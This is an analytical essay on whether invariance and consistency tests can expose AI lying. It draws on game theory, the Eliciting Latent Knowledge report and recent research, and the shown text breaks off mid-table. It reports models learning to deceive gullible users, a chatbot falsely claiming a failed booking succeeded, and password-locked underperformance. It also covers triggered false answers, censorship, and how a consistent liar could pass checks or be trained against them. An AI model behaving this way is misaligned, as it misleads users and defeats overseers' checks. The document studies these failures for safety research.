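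Skyrms nevertheless claimed that universal deception could be stable, contradicting Kant, who thought that a policy of lying whenever it is advantageous would defeat itself. Fallis and Lewis illustrate the kind of game Skyrms used with an imaginary animal species. A female is terrestrial, amphibious or aquatic, with equal probability, and a male must decide where to mate. Terrestrial and amphibious females send the same signal, and the male responds by going to the beach. The female then gets a payoff of 10 and the male gets 8, whereas if he knew her type, she would get 2 and he would get 10. If she is amphibious, the signal has raised the probability he gives to "terrestrial" from 1/3 to 1/2, so it is deceptive on Skyrms's definition.

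Fallis and Lewis compare this to a street performer who hides a ball under one of three cups. If you turn over the third cup and find it empty, the probability that the ball is under the first cup rises from 1/3 to 1/2, wherever the ball is, but nobody has misled you. In his review of the book, Godfrey-Smith (2012) similarly argues that the sender is only saying something weaker than what she knows. This seems right. Fallis (2015), in *Skyrms on the Possibility of Universal Deception*, adds that Skyrms's claim does hold in Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan's wider sense of deception, because the signals leave the receiver less well informed than he could have been.

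Deception can still be common. Godfrey-Smith suggests that the deceptive uses of a signal are those that would undermine it if they became more frequent, such as a vervet monkey's false alarm call to keep a rival away. But *Deception in Sender–Receiver Games* (2015) presents games in which information keeps flowing no matter how frequent deceptive signals are.

Some signals still look deceptive after the receivers have adjusted to them. Female *Photuris* fireflies imitate the mating signal of another genus and eat the males that respond. Once the males' responses reflect this risk, the signal correctly indicates that either a mate or a predator is nearby. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist*, a forum post, asks whether we should then stop calling it deceptive. Fallis and Lewis at first accepted that we should, but their later paper, *Animal deception and the content of signals*, gives a new account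 of what signals mean, under which the mimic does mislead. Martínez argues in *Deception as Cooperation* that definitions like Skyrms's have the opposite fault, because they count some perfectly cooperative signalling as deceptive. So there isn't yet an agreed definition of deception that doesn't refer to belief.

Unlike a firefly's flash, the word "safe" has a meaning that doesn't depend on how one system uses it, because millions of English speakers keep that meaning fixed. A system that misuses the word can keep misleading people as long as they can't tell the system from an honest one. Gregory McWhirter has proposed defining deception as this kind of misuse, in which a sender departs from what the population does. Fallis and Lewis reject this definition, partly because a whole population could use the same misleading strategy, but it describes the patient's situation well.

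She needs to know whether her system would have said something else about a harmful drug. An invariance test wouldn't help her find out. Both kinds of system pass it, so learning that hers has passed shouldn't change her probabilities.

### Sincerity and Accuracy

Bernard Williams, in *Truth and Truthfulness*, distinguishes two virtues, sincerity and accuracy, that help explain what the two sides are defending. Sincerity has the same meaning as before. By accuracy, Williams means taking the trouble to get your beliefs right, so someone can have this virtue and still believe something false through bad luck.

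The lying system found out what the trial showed, so it has Accuracy but lacks Sincerity. The indifferent system lacks both virtues. The mistaken system has Sincerity, but whether it has Accuracy depends on why it relied on the press release. If the full report was unavailable, it may have done as well as it could. If it had the report and ignored it, it still asserted only what it believed, but it broke the stricter rule, which Zheng and colleagues also discuss, that speakers should assert only what their evidence supports.

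Defenders of the invariance test mostly worry about Sincerity, since a system that tells patients one thing and regulators another looks two-faced. A patient who complains about a consistent falsehood may be worried about Sincerity or Accuracy. An interpretationist can answer her complaint about Sincerity by showing that the "lying" system believes what it says. She can then ask how a system that had read the full report came to believe the opposite of what it contained.

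## Which lies does invariance rule out?

An invariance test can catch audience-targeted lies, in which a system tells some people something false and others the truth or a different falsehood. Language models can learn to do this without anyone intending it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct to get thumbs-up ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they badly wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal. The researchers gave some users a background implying that they were gullible or overdependent on the therapist, and had these users reward the chatbot for encouraging them. Even when only 2% of users were in this group, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else sensible advice.

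Williams and colleagues then ran two standard sycophancy benchmarks and a toxicity benchmark on the model, and it scored no differently than before training. An invariance test could do better, because they also found that two patients with almost identical profiles got different responses when one was gullible and the other independent. A patient's gullibility doesn't make a drug any safer, so a tester can vary it without changing the question. Encouragement isn't a factual claim, though, so the tester would have to ask something like whether the drug is addictive.

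The tester also has to include a gullible patient. If the tester draws n users at random and 2% are gullible, the chance of missing all of them is 0.98ⁿ. That chance is 36% with 50 users and 13% with 100, and it doesn't fall below 5% until there are 149. Varying traits on purpose is more efficient, but then the tester has to guess which ones matter.

The same experiments also produced a lie that wasn't aimed at anyone in particular. In another setting, a chatbot tried to book a ticket, and its booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad feedback if the chatbot mentioned the error, so it often learned to say the booking had succeeded. Since all the users reacted this way, the chatbot had no reason to tell them different things, and comparing its answers across users wouldn't reliably expose the lie.

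### Sycophancy

Sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user's views or wishes even when they are wrong, is a more familiar reason for answers to vary. In a study published in *Science*, Myra Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. According to KIOS's *AI's a suck up* (2026), the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases where the forum's readers had decided the poster was in the wrong.

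This comparison with human readers doesn't show a failure of invariance, because a model could be lenient about everyone's behaviour. Testing for invariance requires asking again on behalf of the other person in the dispute. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) explains that the ELEPHANT benchmark does this, and counts it as moral sycophancy when the model tells both people that they aren't at fault. Even if the model uses the same words each time, "you did nothing wrong" is a claim about a different person, and the two answers conflict if one of the two people must have been at fault.

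*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar test with 60 disputes. The researchers wrote up each dispute from both sides using the same facts, and swapped which side they labelled "me". They also let two models each consult a blinded copy of itself, and the models mostly adopted the copy's verdict. So developers can use the same idea both to test a model's consistency and to improve it.

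These are moral judgments, on which people can reasonably disagree. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) ran something very close to an invariance test on questions with factual or objective answers, such as whether an employee can refuse to let an employer track their phone. They took 8,011 real conversations between people and chatbots, added the same question to the end of each, and compared the answers that Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B gave to people of different ages, genders and ethnicities. They scored the answers only for consistency across groups, not for correctness.

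In some areas, the models responded differently to Black and White users, or to women and men, on more than half of the questions. Older users were also more likely than younger ones to get politically conservative answers to factual questions. But a response counted as different if there was a statistically significant shift, such as in the model's probability of saying "yes", and with thousands of conversations even a small shift can be significant. Kearney and colleagues also chose the medical and legal questions on which each model was most uncertain. When the models recommended starting salaries, the largest average gap was just over $400. So the models fail the test, but most users would probably get the same answer most of the time.

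Other researchers have found that accuracy also depends on the user. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) summarizes earlier work in which GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B were less truthful with users who had weaker English, less education or a non-US background. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* reports gaps of up to 3.8% between identities for Llama 3.3 70B, on questions that invite common misconceptions. A probe on the model's activations could distinguish true answers from false ones about equally well whoever the user was, so the model's knowledge seems to have stayed the same while its answers changed. A targeted lie would produce this pattern, but so would a model that is more careless with some users.

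Many assistants now store a profile of the user, which gives them more information for tailoring their answers. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested 14 models on 3,298 messages that invited the model to agree with something doubtful. Placing a matching user profile just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. A conversation containing personal details had a similar effect even when the conversation came from a different person, so the models weren't only tailoring their answers to the individual user.

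The evidence on plain matters of fact is weaker. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) reports that, in eight of nine models, personalization did not significantly change how often the model agreed with a user's wrong answer on an exam-style benchmark. The two results are compatible, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues included moral claims, users' opinions of themselves and other matters with no answer key.

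### When a changed answer isn't a lie

A system can fail an invariance test by chance. Suppose again that an honest system misreads a drug trial's report one time in twenty. Ten people will all hear the same answer with probability 0.95¹⁰ + 0.05¹⁰, or about 0.60, so the system would fail a strict test with ten people about 40% of the time. The tester can guard against this by asking each version of the question several times and checking whether the answers vary more between audiences than within one audience.

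Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, built this kind of control into about 760,000 trials on 11 frontier models. After a model had answered, they asked again with and without a line of pushback from the user, and counted only the difference between the two rates of changed answers as sycophancy. Some models often changed their answers without any pushback. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the rate reached 26% in one setting, and a simple count would have recorded all of those changes as sycophancy.

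The results also depended heavily on how the user pushed back. On moral questions, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often than in the control when the user stated the opposite view fairly confidently, but only 5 points more often when the user mildly questioned the verdict without stating a view. Across the models, susceptibility to one kind of pushback was almost unrelated to susceptibility to the other, so a tester who tries only one could pass a model that would fail the other.

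A changed answer can also be an improvement. Huang and Zhang found that one model reworked arithmetic problems under pressure and corrected itself, while another gave up correct answers without showing any work. Both fail an invariance test, but we'd want the first model to keep correcting itself.

A model that changes a right answer to a wrong one may still be sincere. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that models often give in to users because they treat what the user says as evidence and give it too much weight. They asked four frontier models questions that the models normally got right, adding a claim that supported a wrong answer. The models followed the claim far more often when it came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a reference work, than when it was presented as the user's own belief. If the models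 were trying to please the user, we'd expect the user's own belief to have more influence.

Shapira and colleagues then tested whether the user influenced the models as a source of information or as an audience. In one condition they told the models that the user would see their answers, and in the other that only a private grader would. The user's mistaken claim shifted the answers by about the same amount in both. This suggests that the models weren't saying one thing to the user while believing another. But the experiment may understate the effect of an audience, because in both conditions the researchers told the models that their score depended only on factual correctness, which gave them a reason not to flatter anyone.

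They also found that models that rarely adopt users' suggestions tend to rarely adopt anyone's. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a trustworthy source, the figures were 27% and 98%. Half of these suggestions were correct. Opus 5 would therefore do better on an invariance test partly because it is less likely to adopt suggestions from any source.

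A model that has already called a claim false is harder to excuse for later accepting it. Evans (2026), in *RIT researchers find that AI chatbots have a truth problem*, reports on a test in which five chatbots wrote truths and lies and checked which were which, before a user pressed them to accept the lies. Gemini and DeepSeek gave in more readily, while Claude was more resistant. Ashique KhudaBukhsh, one of the researchers, described the chatbots as playing along with something they knew to be a lie. That may be right, but a model's assessment might instead change when a user insists.

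### What a pass should change

We can put numbers on how much a tester learns. Suppose she thinks a system has an 80% chance of being honest (which includes being honestly mistaken), a 15% chance of being a targeted liar and a 5% chance of being a consistent liar. She expects honest systems and consistent liars to pass 95% of the time, since either might slip up by chance, and targeted liars to pass 5% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a system is honest after it passes is

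(0.80 × 0.95) / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95) = 0.76 / 0.815 ≈ 93.3%.

The same calculation gives the other figures:

| System | Before the test | Chance of passing | After a pass | After a failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest | 80% | 95% | 93.3% | 21.6% |
| Targeted liar | 15% | 5% | 0.9% | 77.0% |
| Consistent liar | 5% | 95% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

These numbers are made up, so they don't measure how common liars are, but they do show how the test works. A pass cuts the chance that the system is a liar of either kind from 20% to 6.7%, which is a large drop for a test that needs no answer key. Nearly all of that drop comes from ruling out targeted lies. The odds that the system is honest rather than a consistent liar stay at 16 to 1, because both pass equally often.

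Running the test again would add little. Ruling out targeted lies completely would raise the chance of honesty to 80/85, or 94.1%, and one pass already brings it within a point of that. Consistent lies accounted for a quarter of the probability she gave to lying before the test, but they account for 86% after a pass, so if she still wants to reduce the risk, she should look for a different kind of test.

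The result also depends on how likely the test is to include users the system lies to. If a targeted liar lies to 2% of users and the tester samples 50 users at random, the liar has about a 36% chance of passing. The probability that a system that passes is a targeted liar is then 6.3%, rather than 0.9%.

A failure is weaker evidence than it may seem, since more than one failing system in five would be honest on these numbers.

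### When does telling everyone the same thing force the truth?

So far we have treated each system's strategy as fixed. But if a developer requires invariance, the system has to choose one thing to tell everyone, and sometimes the best choice will be the truth.

Economists have studied this choice as "cheap talk", meaning claims that nobody can verify and that don't themselves change the speaker's payoff. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) models a speaker who knows whether the world is in state 1 or state 2 and talks to two audiences, who each then choose an action. If the first audience acts on the truth, the speaker gets v₁ in state 1 or v₂ in state 2. If the second audience does, the speaker gets w₁ or w₂. The speaker gets 0 from an audience that is misled.

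In private, the speaker has no reason to lie to the first audience if v₁ and v₂ are both at least 0, and the same goes for the second audience with w₁ and w₂. In public, both audiences hear the same claim, so the payoffs add up. Telling the truth is then worthwhile in both states if

v₁ + w₁ ≥ 0 and v₂ + w₂ ≥ 0.

Here is what the speaker would want to do in three cases if the audiences believed whatever they heard:

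| Payoffs | Private talk with first audience | Private talk with second audience | Same claim to both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| v = (3, −1), w = (−1, 3) | Lie in state 2 | Lie in state 1 | Tell the truth |
| v = (1, 1), w = (−3, 1) | Tell the truth | Lie in state 1 | Lie in state 1 |
| v = (1, −1), w = (1, −1) | Lie in state 2 | Lie in state 2 | Lie in state 2 |

The first row could describe a company talking to a credit-rating agency and a trade union, an example that Farrell and Gibbons use, with high profits in state 1 and low profits in state 2. The company would like the agency to think that profits are high and the union to think that they are low, so in private it has a reason to lie to the agency in state 2 and to the union in state 1. If both must hear the same thing, the company loses more from each lie with one listener than it gains with the other. The sums are 2 and 2, so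 it does best by telling the truth. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline.

In the second row, having to speak publicly stops the company from telling its investors the truth. Suppose the company is talking to its investors and to a rival considering entering its market, which is lucrative in state 1 and poor in state 2. In either state, the company gains by telling investors the truth. But if the rival learns that the market is lucrative, it will enter, which costs the company 3. Since the company must tell both audiences the same thing, the truth in state 1 brings it 1 − 3 = −2, so it says that the market is poor. The investors would have been better off if the company could speak to them privately. Farrell and Gibbons call this case subversion.

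The third row fits the system that tells everyone a drug trial found no liver damage. The drug is harmless in state 1 and harmful in state 2. The seller gains when patients and doctors believe a harmless drug is harmless, and loses with both groups when they learn a harmful drug is harmful. In state 2, the seller gets −2 from the truth and 0 from the lie. The seller already prefers to tell both groups the same thing, so requiring the system to do so changes nothing.

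Requiring invariance can make a speaker lie to both audiences if it would have been honest with only one of them in private, but not if it would have been honest with each. In the latter case, the speaker does at least as well by being honest as by lying with each audience, so it also does at least as well in total.

Farrell and Gibbons also assume that the audiences understand the speaker's incentives, so in the second and third rows the audiences would ignore the claim, just as a patient would ignore a system's claim that a drug is safe if they knew that every system calls every drug safe. Patients who trust a chatbot more than its incentives justify could be misled.

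We can extend the public condition to the model that encouraged gullible patients. Let a share g of users be gullible, and suppose that telling the truth about a drug earns v from each independent user and w, a negative number, from each gullible one, compared with encouraging them. If the model had to tell everyone the same thing, the truth would pay when

(1 − g)v + gw ≥ 0.

With g at 2%, the model does better by telling the truth unless the loss from a gullible user is more than 49 times the gain from an independent one. Invariance therefore protects a small minority well, as long as most people reward the truth. If 60% of users were gullible and the loss and gain were equal, the model would do better to encourage everybody. In the booking setting, nearly everyone disliked hearing about the error, so invariance would give the chatbot no reason to stop lying.

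A speaker can also satisfy the requirement by saying nothing. Suppose that when the company in the first row keeps quiet, the rating agency assumes profits are high and the union assumes they are low. Silence then brings the company 3 in either state, while the truth brings 2. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a boss who won't say which of two employees will get a promotion, because both will stay as long as they have a chance. An AI system that declines to answer anyone is also consistent, so a tester who wants honest answers has to count refusals separately.

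Later laboratory experiments by Battaglini and Makarov, reported in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, support the general idea. Speakers passed on more information in games where truthful communication was an equilibrium, and adding a second audience changed what they told the first. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, complicates the details by giving the speaker three possible types instead of two. In some of these games, information can flow in private but no public statement is credible. If payoffs add up as before, this can happen only when the private conversations reveal just part of the truth, because a speaker who could be fully honest with each audience in private could also be fully honest in public.

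Plato's noble lie is a falsehood that serves its tellers with every audience. In the *Republic*, Socrates proposes telling the citizens of an ideal city that they grew inside the earth, their mother, and that a god mixed gold into those fit to rule, silver into the soldiers, and iron and bronze into the farmers and craftsmen. He wants to persuade the whole city, including the rulers if possible. The story is meant to make everyone loyal to the city and content with their role, so the founders would lose by telling either the rulers or the farmers the truth. Because they have no reason to tell these groups different stories, they would pass an invariance test.

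Glaucon, who is talking with Socrates, doubts that the first generation would believe the story, but thinks that later ones might. If he is right, the city's rulers will eventually repeat it sincerely, and the consistent lie will become a consistent error even though its wording stays the same.

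## Can more questions, settings and checks on behaviour catch a consistent liar?

An AI can easily repeat one false claim to everybody, but a tester can also ask about what the claim implies. For example, a citizen of Plato's city who remembers his younger brother being born could ask why the boy didn't grow inside the earth like everyone else. A defender of the invariance test can therefore demand agreement across related questions, follow-ups, written reasoning and actions, as well as across audiences and framings.

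### How one lie grows

Take the lying system again, which holds that the drug trial found liver damage and tells everyone that it didn't. A tester could widen the test in steps:

| What the tester adds | Example | Claims to keep in line | Chance of no slip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Audiences and framings only | Did the trial find liver damage? | 1 | 98% |
| Five related questions | Did any participants have abnormal liver tests? | 6 | 89% |
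| Three follow-ups to each answer | Which part of the report says so? | 24 | 62% |
| The reasoning written before each answer | Does it mention the liver findings? | 48 | 38% |
| Six decisions | Does the system order liver medicine? | 54 | 34% |

The last column is based on an assumed 2% chance that the system slips on each claim, independently of the others, so its chance of getting through n claims without slipping is 0.98ⁿ.

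Researchers already build such chains of questions. *PICon* (2026) is a method for interrogating chatbots that play a fictional person. When a chatbot claims to have a job, an automated questioner asks for the company, the job title, the manager's name, the office location and the commute. *Telling FIBS* (2026) draws its follow-ups from thirteen categories, including questions about truthfulness, confidence and sources.

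But honest systems slip too, because they misread a question or word an answer badly. If an honest system slips on 1% of claims, it passes all 54 about 58% of the time. It would then be only 1.7 times as likely as a liar to pass the widest test. Adding questions, settings and checks works only if liars contradict themselves more often than honest systems do.

Like Russell's novelist, who makes up a past, the lying system could make up a trial just like the real one except that everyone's liver stayed healthy, and answer every question as if that trial had taken place. More questions make the imaginary trial harder to keep track of, but they can't produce a contradiction unless the system makes a mistake.

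### The diamond and the camera

This leaves open whether a real system would ever learn to keep up such a story, which might take a lot of work. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) argue in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, an Alignment Research Center report, that a system might learn to do this.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of it, the predictor, takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI searches for actions that lead to videos people like. Some of those actions let a thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a picture of it. To predict this video, the predictor must have worked out that someone would tamper with the camera, but nobody watching the video can tell.

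Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on simple cases in which people are sure of the right answer. This training could produce either a "direct translator", which puts what the predictor has worked out into human terms, or a "human simulator", which works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

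| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The diamond stays in plain view | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it in plain view | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it and fakes the video perfectly | "No" | "Yes" |

The training cases all resemble the top two rows, where the reporters agree, so good performance in training doesn't show which reporter the developer has. If the people labelling the cases make a mistake, the human simulator does better in training than the other reporter, because it copies the mistake.

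The human simulator would pass an invariance test because its answer doesn't depend on who is asking. Christiano and colleagues want the reporter to pass on what the predictor has worked out about the diamond. They don't try to define honesty or decide whether the human simulator is lying.

One of their proposals is to compare the reporter's answers across different inputs and penalize inconsistencies. For example, in two nearly identical burglaries, the thief puts a fake picture in front of the camera, but in one of them the picture tears an hour later. The human simulator reports a theft only in that case, because only then would a viewer notice. Someone comparing the two answers should be suspicious, since a later tear can't affect whether the theft happened.

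To pass such comparisons, a bad reporter has to take into account other inputs the trainer might choose. If the trainer picks them at random, the number of possible combinations is enormous. Christiano and colleagues hoped that answering honestly would then take less computation than any other strategy, so that training would favour it.

Their counterexample is a reporter that works out which answers will look consistent under any check a human can apply. They suspect that some false set of answers will always pass, because otherwise people could determine what is true from consistency alone. People choosing between consistent stories usually need another criterion, such as a preference for simple theories that have worked before.

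The false answers might also take little computation to find. The work of keeping a false story consistent depends mostly on how people think, while honest translation gets harder as the predictor becomes more complicated. Christiano and colleagues picture the predictor as a network of linked variables, or nodes. Suppose that honest translation takes one second for every billion nodes, and that keeping a false story consistent takes an hour whatever the size of the network. Honest translation is quicker up to 3.6 trillion nodes. At ten trillion, it takes nearly three times as long as the false story. These times are invented, but with any others, honest translation still eventually becomes slower, as long as the time it needs keeps growing with the network and the time the false story needs doesn't.

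Christiano and colleagues call this argument "very far from watertight", and think it quite possible that some consistency check would give honest translation a large advantage. The argument seems weakest on whether lying consistently is easier than translating honestly. It's hard to deny that false but consistent stories exist, but each extra check makes them harder to produce, and nobody knows how hard honest translation would be in a real system. Christiano and colleagues are also looking for methods that work in the worst case, so they would reject a check that fails in one plausible situation, even if it could catch most liars.

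### Asking a follow-up

In *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks*, Vaugrante, Carlon and colleagues (2025) tested how well models keep a lie going. They told models to deceive users consistently on trivia, translation and maths questions that the models could otherwise answer correctly. After a false answer, they gave the model an unrelated task, then returned to the subject. For trivia they reworded the original question, and for translation and maths they asked a new question that built on the false answer.

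OpenAI's o1 lied on 70.5% of the original questions when the instruction came from the developer rather than the user. It lied again in 91.1% of the follow-ups, and 75.4% of those second lies were consistent with the first. Together, these two follow-up figures mean that about 69% of its lies survived the follow-up. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B lied more often at first but lied again only 7% to 8% of the time, so a single follow-up would have exposed most of their lies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet either refused or made clear what it was doing, for instance by giving a wrong sum alongside the correct one.

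These models are now old. Vaugrante and colleagues suggest that the weaker liars had trouble combining the instruction to deceive with what they had said earlier. If that's right, follow-ups should catch fewer lies as models get better at reasoning.

A tester can also ask the model directly whether it told the truth. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, did this in five settings where Claude models lied. In three of them, the researchers or their colleagues had trained the models to lie. When asked to classify their own statements as truthful or not, the models gave lies a higher suspicion score than truthful statements about 82% of the time (an average AUROC of 0.82). In one setting, the model answered maths problems badly unless it saw a password. Wang and colleagues had this model write the user's next message, and, writing as the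 user, it called 77% of the wrong solutions wrong, but also 40% of the right ones.

An AUROC of 0.82 is good for such a simple method, but Wang and colleagues note that they had trained the models to lie, not to defend the lies coherently in varied contexts, such as when acting as a lie detector. A developer who wanted a consistent liar would also train it to defend its lies in this way.

Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, asked models to rate how likely each answer was to be correct and, separately, how firmly they could defend it. When models deceived, they often rated the answer higher for defensibility than for likely correctness. The low correctness rating mostly persisted when the researchers showed the answer to the same model in a new conversation, without the instruction that had produced it. Detecting deception from this rating gave AUROCs of up to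 0.99 when the researchers had told the model to give a false answer, and up to 0.89 when they hadn't.

It worked less well on models that other researchers had trained to answer yes/no questions falsely whenever a message contained a trigger, such as an informal greeting. Some of these models rated their false answers as very likely to be true. They might have been lying in both the answers and the ratings, or the trigger might have changed what they believed, and we can't tell which from the ratings.

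### Reasoning and actions

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this can reveal that they are lying. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained 13 such liars. One family of these models behaved as if it secretly knew the user's gender. When asked to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, one model in this family reasoned that the user was female and used the feminine form of the verb. When the user asked whether it believed she was male or female, it reasoned that it knew but should deny it, then said it had no information about her gender.

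Here the reasoning and the translation both contradict the denial. A language model that read the reasoning judged whether answers were lies with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing scores 0.5. Cooney and colleagues point out that the score is partly an artefact of choosing liars whose reasoning revealed what they believed. Another of their models did badly on maths questions in English but normally in other languages, so a plain invariance test that varied the language could have caught it.

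A system's behaviour can contradict what it says, even if nobody can read its reasoning. Wang and colleagues trained a model to obey instructions written in a simple cipher and to deny knowing about them. In one conversation, the model exactly followed a hidden instruction to lay out its answer as scrolling updates. Only someone who could read the cipher would notice that the denials were false.

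Actions also make lying more expensive. Take the £60,000 stock of liver medicine that would save £100,000 if patients developed liver damage. If the lying system gives this a 95% probability, it expects to gain

0.95 × £100,000 − £60,000 = £35,000

by buying the medicine. To act as if the drug were harmless, it has to give up this money, whereas repeating "no" costs it nothing. Each further decision adds to the bill, but if the company makes millions from the drug, the system may find the lie worth paying for. It might also buy the medicine and offer an innocent explanation, such as that all companies keep some in stock.

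It is hard to estimate from any of these experiments how many liars such checks would catch. Before researchers can count a false answer as a lie, they need evidence that the model believes otherwise, and they usually get it by finding another setting in which the model reveals that belief. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that this restricts them to liars that can be detected in some setting. They examined seven families of existing models that researchers had trained to deceive, and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. A model that told the same lie in every setting would look mistaken, so researchers would leave it out.

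### Are human liars less consistent?

Psychologists can avoid this problem because they decide who lies in their experiments, so they can count even a perfectly consistent liar as a liar. In a typical study, some participants commit a mock crime and then try to convince an interviewer that they were doing something innocent, while others really do the innocent thing.

*What does consistency reveal about credibility?* combines 52 such studies with about 4,370 participants. It measures the difference between truth-tellers and liars with Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between the two averages divided by the standard deviation. If both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, we can turn g into the chance that a randomly chosen truth-teller is more consistent than a randomly chosen liar:

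| What the interviewer compares | g | Chance that the truth-teller is more consistent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Details within one statement | 0.22 | 56% |
| One person's statements on different occasions | 0.05 | 51% |
| Statements from different members of a group | 0.39 | 61% |
| A statement and the evidence | 1.38 | 84% |

The group result was not statistically significant, and the result for single statements was fragile. The comparison between a person's separate statements is the closest to an invariance test, and there the data favoured no difference by a factor of nearly 10. The only large difference came from comparing statements with evidence, which can't be done using the person's statements alone.

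Liars probably do so well because they prepare. *Does testimonial inconsistency indicate memory inaccuracy and deception?* explains that good liars often just repeat what they said before, while a truthful person's memory can change. Granhag, Mac Giolla and colleagues also note in *Discriminating Between Statements of True and False Intent* that liars can be as consistent as truth-tellers.

The kind of inconsistency also matters. In one study of repeated recall, described in *The effect of credibility assessment techniques on consistency and subsequent memory*, details people added the second time were 87% accurate and details they dropped were 93% accurate, but details that contradicted an earlier account were only 49% accurate. A tester should therefore count contradictions and ignore additions and omissions, or honest answers will fail.

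Vredeveldt, van Koppen and Granhag (2013), in *The inconsistent suspect*, review three ways interviewers have tried to make lying harder: asking unexpected questions, making answers take more mental effort, and using evidence strategically. Masip, Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues (2016), in *Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception*, designed an interview to defeat the strategy of repeating oneself. They asked about both central and minor details of the alibi, pressed people to answer quickly, and repeated the interview a week later without warning. *(In)Consistencies as Cues to Deception*, a thesis, concludes that suspects' counter-strategies may succeed only by making their accounts less consistent in another way, and recommends looking at all kinds of consistency together. This supports the defender's wider test more than the original one.

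These results may not carry over to AI. A model can reread the whole conversation, so it can repeat itself there more easily than a person can. But without stored memories, it can't look up in a new conversation what it invented in the last one. The lying system may say today that three participants had abnormal liver tests and tomorrow that five did. A tester should therefore ask for specific details in separate conversations. However, honest models also make up details, and the lying system can avoid contradicting itself by flatly denying that anyone had an abnormal test, since a denial leaves it much less to remember than an alibi would.

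### Training a model to be consistent

A developer who finds contradictions will be tempted to train the AI to avoid them. Park and colleagues accept that rigorous consistency checks could make it harder for AI systems to deceive people credibly, but warn that training against the checks could produce a more competent and consistent liar. They don't test whether this happens.

Suppose training rewards the lying system only for making its answers agree. The system denies the liver damage in five linked answers but admits in a sixth that some participants had abnormal liver tests. Changing the sixth answer would remove the contradiction, while telling the truth throughout would require changing the other five. If m of n linked answers fit the falsehood, it takes m changes to make them all true and n − m to make them all fit the falsehood. If every answer is equally easy to change, we should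 expect the training to entrench the falsehood when m is more than half of n.

The same applies to the mistaken system, which relied on the press release, if it also picked up one true detail. Before training, that detail might have led a tester to the error, but afterwards the system could deny the detail too. Consistency training would be more helpful to a system that got five answers right and one wrong, since correcting the mistake would be the quickest way to make its answers agree. So the training should make a model's answers more accurate where they are already mostly right, and entrench its falsehoods where they aren't.

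In real training, developers usually also reward correct answers to questions they can check, which could favour truthful answers even when most of the linked answers are false. The size of the lie probably matters too. An AI could deny what one trial found with few changes to an otherwise accurate picture of the world, but denying that alcohol can damage the liver would conflict with so much medicine that admitting it might be easier. Christiano and colleagues hoped that honest reporting would be easier in general.

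The closest experimental evidence comes from Asad and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-32B on nearly 22,000 examples of choosing the unethical option in a scenario. The examples didn't tell the model to deceive anyone or ask it to rate its confidence. Afterwards, the model rated its deceptive answers as easier to defend, but its ratings of how likely they were to be true didn't rise to match. This suggests that training can make a model claim to stand by falsehoods more firmly without making it report believing them more. However, the model wasn't trained for consistency, and it might not have defended those answers if challenged.

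Training on the checks would also make them less useful as a test. Suppose honest systems pass 90% of the time and consistent liars 30%, so a pass triples the odds of honesty. If training raises the liars' pass rate to 90%, a pass no longer changes the odds. The developer can keep some follow-up questions out of training and use them only for testing. Those questions would expose a system that had memorized its answers, but not one that had learned to answer as if the trial had found nothing wrong.

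## Do real models repeat the same falsehood to everyone?

The systems that deny the liver damage are invented, but some real models fairly closely resemble the lying one and the mistaken one. Several Chinese companies train their models to censor politically sensitive subjects, and these models often make false claims while showing signs that they know the claims are false. Other models repeat a false claim because researchers trained them on thousands of fake documents, and they may believe it.

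### Censored models

In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) asked two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models 90 questions on 12 subjects, including the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs. They asked each question ten times and compared the answers with more than 1,500 reference facts. For a question about why the writer Liu Xiaobo was detained in 2008, one of these facts is that he had helped draft Charter 08, which called for democratic freedoms.

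The reference facts came from GPT-4.1 mini, which doesn't censor these subjects, and Gemini 3 Flash checked them. Gemini also judged whether each answer stated a fact, contradicted it or left it out:

| | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B | GPT-4.1 mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
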